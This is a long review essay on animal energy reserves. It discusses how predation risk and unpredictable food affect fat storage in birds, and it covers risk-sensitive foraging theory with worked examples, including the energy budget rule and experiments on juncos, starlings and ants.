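The size of the dunlins' response is plausible. In the worked formula for the best reserve, multiplying the danger per gram by a given factor always lowers the reserve by the same number of grams. If each gram of fat cuts a dunlin's chance of starving by a factor of about 2.7 (k = 1 per gram, a made-up value), a fall of 2.4 g requires fat to become 11 times as dangerous. That would be a huge increase in an ordinary year, but it could easily happen in an estuary that goes from almost no peregrines to many.

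These histories don't show why fat is dangerous. When hawks attack twice as often, an extra hour in the open and a slower take-off both become twice as dangerous, so birds should carry less fat whichever danger is greater.

### Frightened birds that lose weight

Researchers can change the apparent danger without changing the weather or food supply. In *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk in the great tit* (2005), researchers used an automatic system to identify and weigh individual wild great tits through the day, then exposed them to model sparrowhawks. The tits responded by shifting their weight gain to later in the day.

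The researchers thought this pointed to the effect of weight on escape flight rather than to time spent in the open. Postponing a meal does not shorten it, so waiting seems to be no safer for a bird that is in danger only while it feeds. But if a bird flies worse when heavy, waiting helps by keeping it light for longer.

But a heavy bird also burns more energy. If it fattens late, it carries the weight for fewer hours, so it needs slightly less food and spends less time in the open. The risk of being exposed while feeding therefore also favours fattening late, though perhaps less strongly. The model hawks may also have kept the birds in cover in the morning, forcing them to catch up on feeding in the afternoon.

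Birds do not always change when they eat as feeding becomes more dangerous. *Diurnal foraging routines in a tropical bird* describes an experiment on rock firefinches, small African seed-eaters, in an outdoor aviary. The birds always had food, either beside cover or 5 m away from it. If heavier birds are easier to catch, birds with such reliable food should respond to danger by doing most of their feeding at the end of the day. The firefinches fed in two bouts at both distances, and their feeding followed the day's temperature more closely than the danger. They gained about as much mass during the day as birds in colder climates do. However, distance from cover is a milder threat than a swooping hawk, and captive birds may not treat 5 m as dangerous.

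Ducks responded much more strongly. Zimmer and colleagues kept teal and tufted ducks in outdoor aviaries with unlimited food. During three separate weeks over a winter, they drove a radio-controlled car at the birds until they all took off. They did this for 15 minutes at a time, twice each morning for some groups and four times for others, and left control groups undisturbed. They caught and weighed all the birds.

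The teal and tufted ducks that faced the car four times a day lost about 17% of their mass in a week. The controls lost about 5%, probably because of the stress of handling. The disturbed ducks also ate less, even though their feeders were full.

Zimmer and colleagues inferred that the ducks ate less to reach a target weight for flight. Extra flying does not seem to explain the loss, because tufted ducks lost the most weight in the first session, when they took off least often. They lost about 25 g a day for the first four days and then stopped losing weight. Ducks that began a session heavier also lost more, and the birds in each species ended at similar *wing loadings* (body mass divided by wing area).

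The benefit of that weight is less certain, because Zimmer and colleagues calculated it and did not time the birds' escapes. They divided the power a bird can produce by the power it needs to fly, using standard equations for each:

power ratio = 21.94·m^(2/3) / (6.333·m^(7/6)) ≈ 3.46 / √m

where m is body mass in kilograms. A bird that loses 17% of its mass improves this ratio by 1/√0.83, or about 10%, which is the gain they reported. The same equation would give the same gain to a bird that lost weight because it was ill or too frightened to eat. It also assumes that a lighter bird has less power available, which is reasonable if the bird loses muscle but not if it loses only fat. A duck that lost only fat might therefore gain more than 10%.

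### Frightened birds that gain weight

Danger can also make birds heavier. Yellowhammers got fatter when a predator was present in one of Lilliendahl's experiments, while greenfinches lost weight in another. Walters and colleagues found a small gain in cowbirds, in an experiment separate from the one on food restriction.

Eighty cowbirds lived in four large aviaries with unlimited food. For ten days they heard hawk and owl calls and saw stuffed hawks twice a day. For another ten days the calls and stuffed birds were of harmless species, and each aviary had both treatments. The cowbirds were 2% heavier after the predator treatment than after the harmless one, and the extra mass was fat. They flew straight up a test chamber just as fast. When a flag startled them at the feeder, they took off almost 10 degrees more steeply but more slowly, and put about the same energy into the flight. The predator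 treatment changed how they escaped, but there was no sign that the extra fat made them worse at it.

The usual explanation for such gains is that hawks interrupt feeding, which makes extra fat worth carrying. The cowbirds' feeders stood in the open, and Walters and colleagues saw the birds stop feeding and fly up to perch when a stuffed hawk appeared. Both duck species feed mainly at night, and the car disturbed them for at most an hour in the morning, so they still had plenty of time to eat. Interruption can therefore explain why the cowbirds gained and the ducks did not, but something else must have caused the ducks' loss.

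The size of a bird's reserves probably matters too. Even at the end of a disturbed week, the ducks were about 50% heavier than lean birds of their species, so they could lose weight with little danger of starving. A small songbird with only enough fat for a night or two cannot lose weight as safely. This may explain why Zimmer and colleagues put weight loss under threat at 6–16% in ducks but only 2–5% in small songbirds. Small reserves would not by themselves make a songbird gain weight.

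Walters and colleagues also consider food supply. After comparing 30 British species, MacLeod and colleagues had suggested that birds gain weight under threat mostly where food is plentiful enough that they can meet their needs despite the predators. Food supply cannot be the only factor, since the ducks had unlimited food and still lost weight. Wild song sparrows that heard predators also ate less of the extra food researchers gave them, and ended up in worse condition. The sparrows may have moved to safer places with poorer food, which the cowbirds could not do.

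The timing of the weighing may also have contributed to the different results. Walters and colleagues exposed their cowbirds to predator calls and stuffed hawks on days 1–4 and 7–8, then weighed them at the end of day 10, after two quiet days. Zimmer and colleagues weighed their ducks straight after the last disturbance. If frightened birds eat less during the danger and more afterwards, the cowbirds could show a gain and the ducks a loss even if both species responded in the same way. Walters and colleagues suspect that their birds fed hardest when the threat was absent. Weighing the birds daily through the threatening and quiet days would test this.

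Stress could also have made the cowbirds fatter, because long exposure to stress hormones can increase appetite and fat storage. Zimmer and colleagues argue that their ducks lost weight strategically rather than because of stress, since they found no difference in the stress hormone corticosterone between disturbed and undisturbed ducks. They had not published those measurements.

### Slower escape or longer exposure

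Large fat loads clearly make escape harder. A migrating warbler carrying 60% extra mass takes off 26% more slowly, which is probably a serious danger. Kullberg and colleagues noted that sedge warblers were the most common prey among their group of warblers at one falcon colony near Crete, although reed warblers were much more common in Greece in autumn. The difference in fat between the two species could explain this, but they also differ in habits.

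For a small bird that stays put in winter, extra fat probably adds more danger through greater exposure to predators than through slower escape. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model of a caching tit, slower escape accounts for only about a third of the danger of an extra gram of fat, though that share depends on assumed values. The flight experiments suggest that the share could be smaller for the daily gains of under 10% that tits make, but they cannot rule out a larger one. None of these studies recorded how often attacking hawks caught birds whose fat reserves were known.

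That measurement would show how much carrying fat reduces a bird's chance of escape, but it would take a great many attacks. If a hawk caught a lean bird in 10% of attacks and a fat one in 12%, researchers would need about 3,800 attacks on each kind of bird to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Dekker watched peregrines and dunlins on the Fraser estuary for more than 1,000 hours over eight winters, but an observer on the shore cannot tell how fat each dunlin is.

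An experiment could more easily separate the danger of escaping slowly from the danger of feeding in the open. Researchers could put feeders where no hawk can reach, so that birds could gain and maintain fat without spending extra time in the open but would still have to cross open ground to drink or roost. They could then show some of the birds a model hawk on the open ground. If those birds became leaner than the others, slower escape would be the likely reason, because feeding would expose neither group. If they stayed as fat as the others, the usual response to hawks would more probably come from the danger of feeding in the open. The researchers would also have to record how much each bird ate, to check that fear had not reduced its appetite.

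## Do animals store more when food becomes unpredictable?

Researchers can test the starvation side of the trade-off more easily than the predation side, because they can interrupt an animal's meals and then weigh it. If reserves are insurance, an animal should carry more when its food becomes less reliable. In the worked formula for the best reserve, making shortages longer adds much more fat than making them more frequent. Most experimenters have taken food away for only a few hours at a time, so even a bird that followed the formula exactly might gain little.

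### The first experiments

In 1990 Ekman and Hake reported that greenfinches kept their reserves close to the minimum while food was abundant and added to them when foraging success became unpredictable. Birds that stored whatever they could find would have been fatter when food was abundant. In 1995 Bednekoff and Krebs varied the hours in which great tits could feed. When feeding time was limited and unpredictable, the birds gained mass even though they ate less.

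Interrupting meals usually reduces the amount of food as well as its reliability. *Great Tit Fat Reserves under Unpredictable Temperatures* (Bednekoff, Biebach and Krebs, 1994) avoided this problem by varying temperature instead of food. The great tits lived either at a steady 8.5 °C or at temperatures that varied from day to day between 1.5 °C and 15.5 °C, with the same midpoint. Each change came just after lights-out, too late for a bird to eat in preparation. The birds were heavier in the evening when temperatures were unpredictable, although they ate the same amount.

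Not every species stores more. Zebra finches did not gain weight when Dall and Witter interrupted their feeding unpredictably, although they moved about less. One reason Higginson and colleagues gave for animals failing to respond to a new feeding regime is that their stock has had plentiful food for many generations, which may be true of laboratory zebra finches.

Low-ranking birds offer a natural version of the same test, because dominant birds drive them off food and make their supply less reliable. Observers have often found them to be fatter than dominant birds, as theory predicts. Haftorn's dominant great tit, which lost weight in autumn, fits this pattern. Exceptions include a study at Polish bird feeders that found no link between rank and fat, perhaps because there was enough food for all. Birds of different rank may also differ in age or in where they feed. In captive Carolina chickadees,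 both dominant and subordinate birds stored more fat when researchers fed them irregularly.

### Nineteen weeks of missed meals

Much of the recent work uses European starlings. Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance*, kept 69 wild-caught juveniles in four indoor aviaries for 19 weeks. In two aviaries the birds always had food. In the other two, automatic feeders withheld food for five hours of a 15-hour day, five days a week, at a different time each day. This removed about a quarter of the birds' weekly feeding time.

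At the end of the experiment, the birds with interrupted food were 2.1 g heavier than the others, a little under 3% of the weight of a 75 g starling. The difference was about 0.1 g at weeks 5 and 8 and 1.8 g at week 14. Averaged over all weeks, the difference in mass was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), though it varied significantly from week to week.

The evidence from fat was clearer. The birds with interrupted food averaged 3.6 for visible fat on a scale from 0 to 8, and the controls averaged 3.1. The main scorer knew which group each bird was in, but a second scorer who did not know checked 14 of the birds and largely agreed.

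Andrews and colleagues assigned food treatments to whole aviaries rather than individual birds, so a difference between aviaries could look like an effect of food. Their results did not change when they accounted for aviary in the analysis, but this is a weak check with only two aviaries per treatment.

The birds with interrupted food did not seem to eat more than the controls, averaging 10.0 g a day compared with 10.5 g. However, the researchers could not measure how much the birds ate on the two days a week when they all had food all day, so the birds with interrupted food may have caught up somewhat then.

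### Gaining weight while eating less

Bateson, Andrews and colleagues (2021), in *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*, measured starlings' daily food intake in four experiments. Each experiment used six birds, and the same six males took part in the first three. Each bird wore a microchip, and a balance under the perch at the feeding station recorded its weight. All the birds began with a week of reliable food.

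In the first three experiments, the researchers then withdrew the food for 12 randomly chosen periods out of 20, each lasting 20 minutes. In the fourth, a starling had to peck a lighted key to open the feeder for ten seconds. At first every peck worked, then 40% of them, then 20%. The birds in this fourth experiment never faced more than a few minutes without food, so it tested their response to only very mild uncertainty.

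Across the four experiments, the birds were 1.5 g heavier at dusk when food was unreliable. That is about 2% of body mass for a starling of 75–80 g, although Bateson and colleagues describe it as about 3%. At dawn the birds were only 0.5 g heavier, and the true difference could have been zero. Dusk weight includes food still in the gut, and in the first three experiments the researchers estimated dusk weight 20 minutes after the last possible interruption, so some of the gain may have been a recent meal rather than fat.

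The birds also ate 13% less. In the fourth experiment they pecked more often and ate faster whenever the feeder opened, but not enough to make up for the failed pecks. They were more motivated to feed, as Anselme and colleagues would expect, but they did not gain weight by eating more.

Bateson and colleagues calculated *energetic efficiency*, the body mass a bird maintains per gram of food, and found that it rose by about 18%. Most of this increase follows from the birds eating less, since a bird that eats 13% less and keeps the same weight is already 15% more efficient by this measure. The useful finding is that the birds did not get thinner, which means they absorbed more energy from their food or used less.

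The starlings probably absorbed slightly more energy from their food. Their droppings contained about 1% less energy per gram, which is far too small a change to offset a 13% cut in food, but the researchers could not collect all the droppings and so do not know the total energy lost. Resting more does not seem to be the main explanation either. In four of the five aviaries the birds spent more time sitting still on a high perch, but in the fifth they spent much less.

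The remaining possible explanation is a lower metabolic rate, which Bateson and colleagues did not measure. Broggi and Nilsson (2023), in *Individual response in body mass and basal metabolism*, measured it in wild great tits kept for three weeks in outdoor cages in southern Sweden. Every bird went through two treatments, each lasting five or six days. In the starvation treatment, the researchers halved the food supply, cut it to a quarter for the last two days, and removed the food tray at unpredictable times for half an hour to four hours. In the predation treatment, they frightened the birds with a model falcon, a stuffed stoat, a stuffed sparrowhawk, alarm calls, or a person chasing them.

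The treatments did not change the weight of the 56 birds. The researchers also measured the overnight oxygen consumption of 42 of them. In these birds, *basal metabolic rate* (the energy a resting, fasting animal uses when it is neither hot nor cold) fell by about 7% after the starvation treatment, but the predation treatment had no effect.

A 7% saving is modest, since a small tit that uses 45 kJ a day at rest would save only about 3 kJ, the energy in less than a tenth of a gram of fat. It may save even less on a cold night, because it must replace the heat it loses regardless of its basal rate. Broggi and Nilsson did not measure how much the birds ate, so we cannot tell how large a food shortage the lower rate had to offset. They also mixed several kinds of threat, and point out that responses to different predators may have cancelled out.

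The two studies suggest that a bird can prepare for shortage by storing more energy or by needing less, so measuring only weight may miss the response. Bateson and colleagues found that efficiency stayed high for a week or two after reliable food returned, while dusk weight soon fell back.

They also found that lighter birds gained more. When the birds in one aviary weighed 1 g more than those in another, their gain at dawn was about 0.45 g smaller. Greater competition at the feeder was associated with an extra gain of 1.8 g. Both findings fit the insurance explanation, since a lean bird or one that has to queue for food is in greater danger of running out. However, they rest on only eight aviary results, several of them from the same birds.

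### Irregular food and unpredictable food

When a bird's meals disappear at random, its food supply has gaps and it does not know when they will come. Andrews and colleagues compared interrupted food with constant food, so their experiment could not separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of their unpredictability. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, gave two groups of starlings the same gaps and warned only one of them.

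Researchers kept 16 adult starlings in individual cages for 32 days. On 16 of those days, in no regular pattern, each bird had no food for five hours, starting at any hour between 13:00 and 20:00. For the hour before, the researchers could change the inside of the food bowl from black to green. Both groups of birds saw the green bowl on 16 days, but only one group could use it to predict the loss of food.

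| Group | Chance of losing food after a green bowl | Chance of losing food after a black bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Warned (8 birds) | 100% | 0% |
| Unwarned (8 birds) | 50% | 50% |

Any difference between the groups that is not due to chance should therefore come from the birds' ability to predict the gaps. An earlier attempt failed because the starlings gave no sign of learning the signal, a half-hour dimming of the lights. This time the warned birds learned it, and changed their feeding more and more as the days passed.

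Parker and colleagues expected the warned birds to eat more before the food disappeared, but the birds ate less. Starlings may be unable to eat enough in advance. At the start, these birds ate about 11.6 g over a 15-hour day, so they missed nearly 4 g in a five-hour gap. To make that up beforehand, they would have had to eat about six times as fast as usual for an hour. Parker and colleagues suggest that a flying bird's short gut makes such a meal difficult, although some finches eat extra in anticipation.

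Although they ate less, the warned birds lost less weight on days without food and regained less afterwards. Parker and colleagues infer that the signal led the birds to lower their energy use before the shortage began. This is plausible, and some animals learn to do so. But the researchers did not measure energy use or film the birds during the gaps, and the birds spent less time sitting still during the warning hour than before.

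The unwarned birds were heavier overall, as the insurance hypothesis predicts, but the experiment is weak evidence that uncertainty made them store more. If it had, the unwarned group should have gained weight faster as the warned birds learned the signal. Instead, both groups gained weight at the same rate, about 1.4 g over the 32 days. Because the difference between the groups did not grow, it could have been there from the start. The groups' weights did not differ significantly on the first day, but with eight birds per group, a difference of a gram or two could easily have gone undetected.

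The difference in sex ratio between the groups makes this more likely. The unwarned group had six males and two females, and the warned group had four of each. Male starlings in Andrews and colleagues' experiment were about 3.9 g heavier than females, which alone would make the unwarned group about 1 g heavier on average. Parker and colleagues adjusted for sex in their analysis, but with so few birds they could estimate the adjustment only roughly.

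The sample is also small for an effect of this size. Starlings vary by about 4 g around their group's average, so with eight birds in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2 g. Researchers would need nearly 70 birds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2 g difference from a single weighing. Repeated weighing tracks each bird's changes much better, so the results on daily losses and gains are more convincing than the difference in average weight.

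Birds that responded most strongly to the signal also had the steadiest weights. But this comparison includes both groups, and the unwarned birds had no reason to respond to the signal. The result may largely reflect the difference between the groups rather than show that better learners within a group regulate their weight better.

Parker and colleagues also had no group with constant food. Both groups increased their daily intake by about 18% over the month, but living in a small cage, rather than the missed meals, might have caused this.

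### Can a warning replace fat?

A bird that can predict a shortage in time to act on it can carry less fat. The worked formula gives a rough estimate of how much less. If the bird burns 10% less during the shortage, each gram of fat lasts longer, and k rises from 4 to about 4.4 per gram. Its best reserve then falls from 1.32 g to 1.22 g, and it is slightly less likely to starve.

That is a small saving of fat for a large reduction in energy use. A warning would help more if the bird could eat enough beforehand to cover the whole gap, since it would then need no extra fat for gaps it could foresee. Starlings given an hour's notice of a five-hour gap did not eat enough to cover it. A day's notice might have a different effect, but no one has tested it this way.

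The signal also has to be reliable. A bird that keeps smaller reserves because it expects a warning is in danger if a shortage arrives without one. Parker and colleagues' warned birds never faced this, because the green bowl came before every gap. In the wild, a falling temperature or a darkening sky is a less certain sign, so birds should probably keep some extra fat even if they can often predict bad weather.

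### What the body gives up

If birds store more without eating more, they must get the energy some other way. Andrews and colleagues tested whether it came from *somatic maintenance*, the work of keeping the body in repair. They pulled out a tail feather from each starling and measured how fast it grew back, then did so again during the experiment. Feathers averaged 53.9 mm in the birds with interrupted food and 56.2 mm in the controls, a difference of about 4%.

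They also measured *telomeres*, the repeated stretches of DNA that protect the ends of chromosomes and shorten with age, but this evidence is less convincing than the feather result. In blood cells, average telomere length fell by 209 base pairs in the birds with interrupted food and by 77 in the controls. The difference of 132 base pairs is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance. In a more detailed analysis, the longest telomeres were shorter in the birds with interrupted food. But the gap between the groups' averages was widest after two weeks and narrower later, whereas a slowly accumulating loss should widen the gap over time.

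Either loss could come from the missed meals rather than from the fat. Building 2 g of fat takes about 74 kJ, or little more than half a kilojoule a day over 19 weeks. Carrying it takes more, perhaps 3 or 4 kJ a day if energy use rises in proportion to mass. A starling that eats 10 g of dry food a day probably obtains over 100 kJ from it, so it would hardly need to slow its feather growth to build and carry the fat. It may be cutting back on repair because its food is uncertain, and storing a little more fat for the same reason.

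Experiments on other species have given similar but inconclusive results. In 2005 Wiersma and Verhulst mixed zebra finches' seed with chaff, so the birds had to work longer for it. The finches used less energy each day and regrew a plucked feather more slowly. Cornelius and colleagues found in 2017 that chickadees with unpredictable food grew fatter while parts of their immune defence weakened. Marasco and colleagues found more DNA damage in zebra finches with unpredictable food, but had earlier found that such birds lived longer. Andrews and colleagues suggest that food insecurity may shift the balance between survival and breeding, which could explain how caged birds can repair themselves less and still live longer.

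To separate the harm of carrying fat from the harm of saving energy, researchers could measure feather growth in warned and unwarned birds that lose the same amount of feeding time. If the harm comes from fat, feathers should grow more slowly in the unwarned birds, which carry more of it. If it comes from using less energy, feathers should grow more slowly in the warned birds.

A disadvantage that grows with each gram of fat adds to c in the worked formula and so lowers the best reserve, but one that comes from the body using less energy, whatever the bird weighs, leaves the best reserve unchanged.

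### How large the effect is

Birds whose food becomes unreliable usually gain weight or hold it steady, often on the same food or less. The gain is small.

| Study | Birds and treatment | Change in weight | Food eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | 69 starlings, 19 weeks | +2.1 g (3%) at the end, almost none at weeks 5 and 8 | no clear change |
| Bateson and colleagues | 12 starlings in four experiments, 1–2 weeks of unreliable food | +1.5 g (2%) at dusk, unclear at dawn | 13% less |
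| Parker and colleagues | 16 starlings, 32 days | +1.4 g (2%) in both groups | 18% more in both groups |
| Broggi and Nilsson | 56 great tits, 5–6 days | none | not measured |

The studies disagree about food intake, perhaps because the shortages differed. Parker and colleagues took food away on only half the days, so their birds had more chance to make up the lost food than birds deprived on five or more days a week. Mammals can also add fat when food is short. In 2010 Li and colleagues reported that mild calorie restriction made female mice accumulate fat.

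A weight gain of 2–3% is less than a tit gains between morning and dusk, but laboratory shortages are also mild. A starling that misses five hours of feeding probably burns well under a gram of fat, and after a few weeks it has learned that food always returns. Andrews and colleagues think their method may underestimate the response of wild birds, which can't predict when a snowstorm will end.

Comparisons between wild species suggest that long-lasting differences in food supply affect how much fat animals carry. Rogers (1987), in *Predation Risk and Fasting Capacity*, compared birds that feed on the ground, where snow can bury their food overnight, with birds that feed in trees, where snow seldom does. In four sets of records from the eastern half of the United States, ground-feeders had the most visible fat, tree-feeders had the least, and species that fed in both places were in between.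 At dawn, juncos and tree sparrows were fatter than downy woodpeckers and tufted titmice.

To test whether ground-feeding birds are simply fatter than tree-feeding birds, Rogers and Smith (1993), in *Life‐History Theory in the Nonbreeding Period*, compared the two groups in regions with harsh winters (Wisconsin and Michigan) and mild ones (Tennessee and the Pacific coast around the Canadian border). Ground-feeders carried relatively high reserves only where winters were harsh, and tree-feeders were lean in both. Cold alone cannot explain this, because tree-feeders in Michigan have the same cold nights. But some tree-feeders, including titmice, hide food, and a cache can replace body fat. The comparison is strong evidence that birds with a secure food supply stay lean, whether the supply is naturally secure or they secure it by hoarding.

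The white-winged snowfinch faces more severe uncertainty about food, since fresh snow can bury a feeding ground in minutes. Dirren and colleagues found that fat made up about 20% of its weight in winter, near the top of the 5–25% range for small lowland songbirds. Males carried about 9.0 g of fat in December and 4.0 g in April.

The snowfinches did not seem to add fat in response to each cold day. From December to February they were about 0.14 g heavier for each degree warmer the previous day had been, although the data are also consistent with no link. Gosler's great tits were fatter after a cold spell. Dirren and colleagues concluded that snowfinches fatten mainly on a seasonal programme that prepares them for bad weather before it arrives. If so, their response to unpredictable food has evolved as part of their yearly cycle, and an experiment that interrupts their meals for a week might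 detect almost no response.

We cannot attribute all of the snowfinches' large reserves to uncertain food. Predators are generally scarcer at high elevations, so fat may also be safer to carry there. Dirren and colleagues did not measure predation. They caught their birds at feeders that local people had kept stocked for years, so food may have been more reliable for these snowfinches than for others.

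## Do animals gamble when their reserves are too low?

An animal whose stores are too small to last the night can still change where it feeds. If a steady food source can't provide enough before dark, an unpredictable one might. Researchers call an animal risk-averse if it prefers the steadier source and risk-prone if it prefers the more variable one. Risk here means variance in food rather than danger, so the risk-prone choice may give the animal its best chance of survival.

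### The junco experiments

Models of foraging before 1980 often assumed that animals maximize their average energy gain, as Houston and Rosenström (2023) point out in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*. Such an animal would have no preference between a steady feeder and a variable one with the same average yield.

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam tested this in 1980 with seven yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating songbirds. Each bird chose between a perch with a fixed number of seeds and a perch where the number varied around the same average. Five juncos could feed fast enough to cover their energy needs for 24 hours, and they preferred the fixed perch. Four fed too slowly to do so, and they preferred the variable one. Two birds took part in both conditions and switched their preference.

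Caraco and his co-authors used the birds' choices to estimate what each number of seeds was worth to them. Each extra seed added less value than the last when the birds had a surplus, and more when they were falling short. Suppose a bird with a surplus has a 50% chance of surviving if it finds no seeds, 90% if it finds four and 100% if it finds eight. Four certain seeds give it a 90% chance, while a gamble with even odds of none or eight gives it 75%. If the bird is falling short and the three chances are 0%, 10% and 60%, the certain seeds give it 10% and the gamble gives it 30%.

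Seven birds are a small sample, and the birds that fed slowly may have chosen differently only because they were hungry. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues let juncos choose between a feeder that always gave four millet seeds and one that gave either one or seven with equal chances. The birds preferred the fixed four seeds at 19 °C and the gamble at 1 °C. This is better evidence because the birds had the same choice at both temperatures and the cold raised their energy needs, although a cold bird may also be hungrier.

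### The energy budget rule

Stephens showed in 1981 why a small bird in winter should behave like this. Let R be the energy the bird needs at dusk to last until morning. The bird can choose between food sources with the same average return. Its energy at dusk has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which is larger if it uses the more variable source. If the energy follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance that the bird falls short is

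Φ(z), where z = (R − μ) / σ

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the requirement exceeds the mean, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below that point. Φ(z) rises with z, so the bird is safest when z is smallest. A normal distribution is a reasonable assumption because a day's food is the sum of many small finds. Stephens and Charnov (1982), in *Optimal foraging*, showed that total energy gain tends towards this distribution when an animal finds food at random.

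The effect of variance follows from differentiating z with respect to σ:

dz/dσ = (μ − R) / σ²

If the bird expects to have more than it needs (μ > R), this is positive, so a more variable source makes a shortfall more likely. If it expects less than it needs, this is negative, so a more variable source makes a shortfall less likely. The *energy budget rule* is therefore to choose the steady source when expected energy exceeds the requirement and the variable source when it does not.

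Suppose the bird needs 100 units at dusk. The steady source has a standard deviation of 5 units and the variable one has a standard deviation of 20.

| Expected energy at dusk | Chance of falling short, steady source | Chance of falling short, variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2% | 31% |
| 90 | 98% | 69% |

A bird that expects 110 units will almost certainly survive if it feeds steadily. One that expects 90 will probably die either way, but gambling raises its chance of surviving from 2% to 31%.

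The formula also covers sources with different averages. A bird that can reach 110 units on the steady source should refuse a variable source that would bring it to 120 on average, because it would have a 16% chance of falling short on the variable source.

The expected energy at dusk includes the reserves the bird already has. Suppose it gains 80 units in a day on average. If it wakes with 30 units, it expects 110 and should feed steadily. If it wakes with 10, it expects 90 and should gamble. Larger reserves therefore make it more likely that the safe option will be enough. They also make bad luck less dangerous, since a bird that wakes with 60 units falls short only 2% of the time even on the variable source. An animal should gamble only when its reserves are too small, so one near its optimal reserve level should seldom need to.

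### Gambling after a win and after a loss

The bird in Stephens's model picks one source and stays with it all day, but a real bird can choose again after every visit. The rule still holds if the bird applies it before each visit. Suppose a bird has three visits left before dark and needs eight more seeds. One feeder always gives two seeds per visit, and the other gives none or four with equal chances. Three visits to the first feeder would bring only six seeds, so the bird should gamble on the second.

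If the bird wins four seeds on its first gamble, it needs four more from the remaining two visits and should switch to the safe feeder, which guarantees them. If it loses, it still needs eight seeds and has to gamble and win both times. Its overall chance of getting eight seeds is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. A bird that gambled on all three visits would have a 50% chance, and one that never gambled would have no chance.

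A win may therefore raise the bird's reserves enough to make the safe feeder the better choice, but Houston and Rosenström show that the rule never predicts a switch away from the variable source after a loss. Animals in experiments often do the opposite. Rats tend to return to a variable option after a good result, and monkeys and people tend to return after a win and leave after a loss. This is evidence against the rule as an account of how these animals choose, but it is weaker evidence about a bird in real danger, because the animals tested were rarely close to starving.

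### Why the preference should fade

The rule shows which choice is better but not how much better. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, measured this as the difference in survival between a variable source and a constant one with the same average. The next table applies their measure to the bird that needs 100 units, with a standard deviation of 20 for the variable source.

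| Expected energy at dusk | Survival, constant source | Survival, variable source | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 |
| 130 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| 110 | 100% | 69.1% | 30.9 |
| 90 | 0% | 30.9% | 30.9 |
| 70 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.6% | 0.6 |

Natural selection can act strongly on a bird's choice between steady and variable food only when the energy it can expect is close to what it needs to survive. A bird that expects far more will live whatever it chooses, and one that expects far less will almost certainly die. Lim and colleagues therefore expect the preference to weaken at both extremes, which could explain why many experimenters have found none.

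This gradual rule fits more results than the original partly because it excludes fewer of them. Lim and colleagues accept that where selection is weak, an animal may prefer variance, avoid it or ignore it. A test therefore has to use animals whose expected energy is close to what they need.

Houston and Rosenström also object to the common belief that an animal with low reserves should always gamble. Early in the day, a very lean bird may die before dusk if its next few visits bring nothing. In models that include this danger, the steady source can be the better choice even when the bird expects to fall short of its needs for the night.

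The chance to breed can give even a well-fed animal good reason to gamble. Suppose an animal needs 1 unit of food to survive and 3 to breed, weights both goals equally, and expects 2.9 units. A constant source ensures survival but rules out breeding, so the animal scores 0.5 out of 1. A variable source with a standard deviation of 1 gives it a 97% chance of surviving and a 46% chance of breeding, for a score of about 0.72. In an experiment on Siberian jays, breeding birds preferred high variance and unrelated subordinates preferred low variance, which may reflect such a difference in goals.

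### Memory that is less exact for larger amounts

Kacelnik and colleagues have proposed that animals avoid variance as a side effect of how they perceive amounts. According to Weber's law, an animal distinguishes two amounts by their ratio, so it can tell one seed from two more easily than 11 from 12. *Scalar utility theory* assumes that an animal's error in remembering an amount grows in proportion to that amount.

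Lim and colleagues illustrate the theory with two feeders, one that always gives 5 units and one that gives 3 or 7 with equal chances. Starlings' memories of an amount have a standard deviation of about 30% of that amount, which is 0.9 for the memory of 3 and 2.1 for the memory of 7. The remembered values therefore cluster tightly around 3 and spread widely around 7. Their average is still 5, but their median is 4.2, meaning that half of them fall below 4.2 and half above. An animal that compares medians will choose the steady feeder, however hungry it is.

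The result depends on how the animal uses its memory. If it recalls one value at random for each feeder and picks the feeder with the larger value, it chooses the variable feeder about 45% of the time, a slight preference for the steady one. If it compares averages, it has no preference. Lim and colleagues argue that the theory describes aversion to variance without explaining it, because it gives no reason for an animal to use any measure other than the average.

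They also argue that natural selection should remove the habit of comparing remembered medians, because it can lead an animal to choose less food. Such an animal would prefer a feeder that always gives 5 units to one that gives 3 or 9 equally often, because the second feeder's remembered median is only 4.5, even though its average is 6.

Ants do make this kind of mistake. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues (2021) trained black garden ants to link one scent with a sugar solution of constant strength and another with one that was sometimes weak and sometimes strong. After eight visits, each ant chose between the two scents in a Y-shaped maze with no food in it. They tested 40 ants in the third experiment and 64 in each of the others.

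| Steady solution (molar) | Variable solution | Average of variable solution | Geometric mean of variable solution | Estimated share choosing steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 or 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 54% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 or 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.71 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 18% |

In the second experiment, most ants chose the steady solution although the variable one contained more sugar on average. In the third, they showed no clear preference although the variable solution was two-thirds stronger on average. The two solutions in the third experiment had equal *geometric means* (for two values, the square root of their product), so an ant that perceives sweetness by ratios should judge them equal.

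The fourth experiment fits less well. The variable solution had the higher geometric mean, but the ants' slight preference for it could be due to chance. De Agrò and colleagues suggest that ants may not perceive solutions above 1.5 molar as any sweeter. Disappointment might also explain part of the aversion, since these ants respond badly to weak sugar after tasting stronger sugar.

These ants avoided variance even though the researchers had kept their colonies without food for four days. That is weak evidence against the energy budget rule, because workers pool their food and an ant does not starve after one bad trip. Whole colonies of the same species showed no preference in an earlier experiment.

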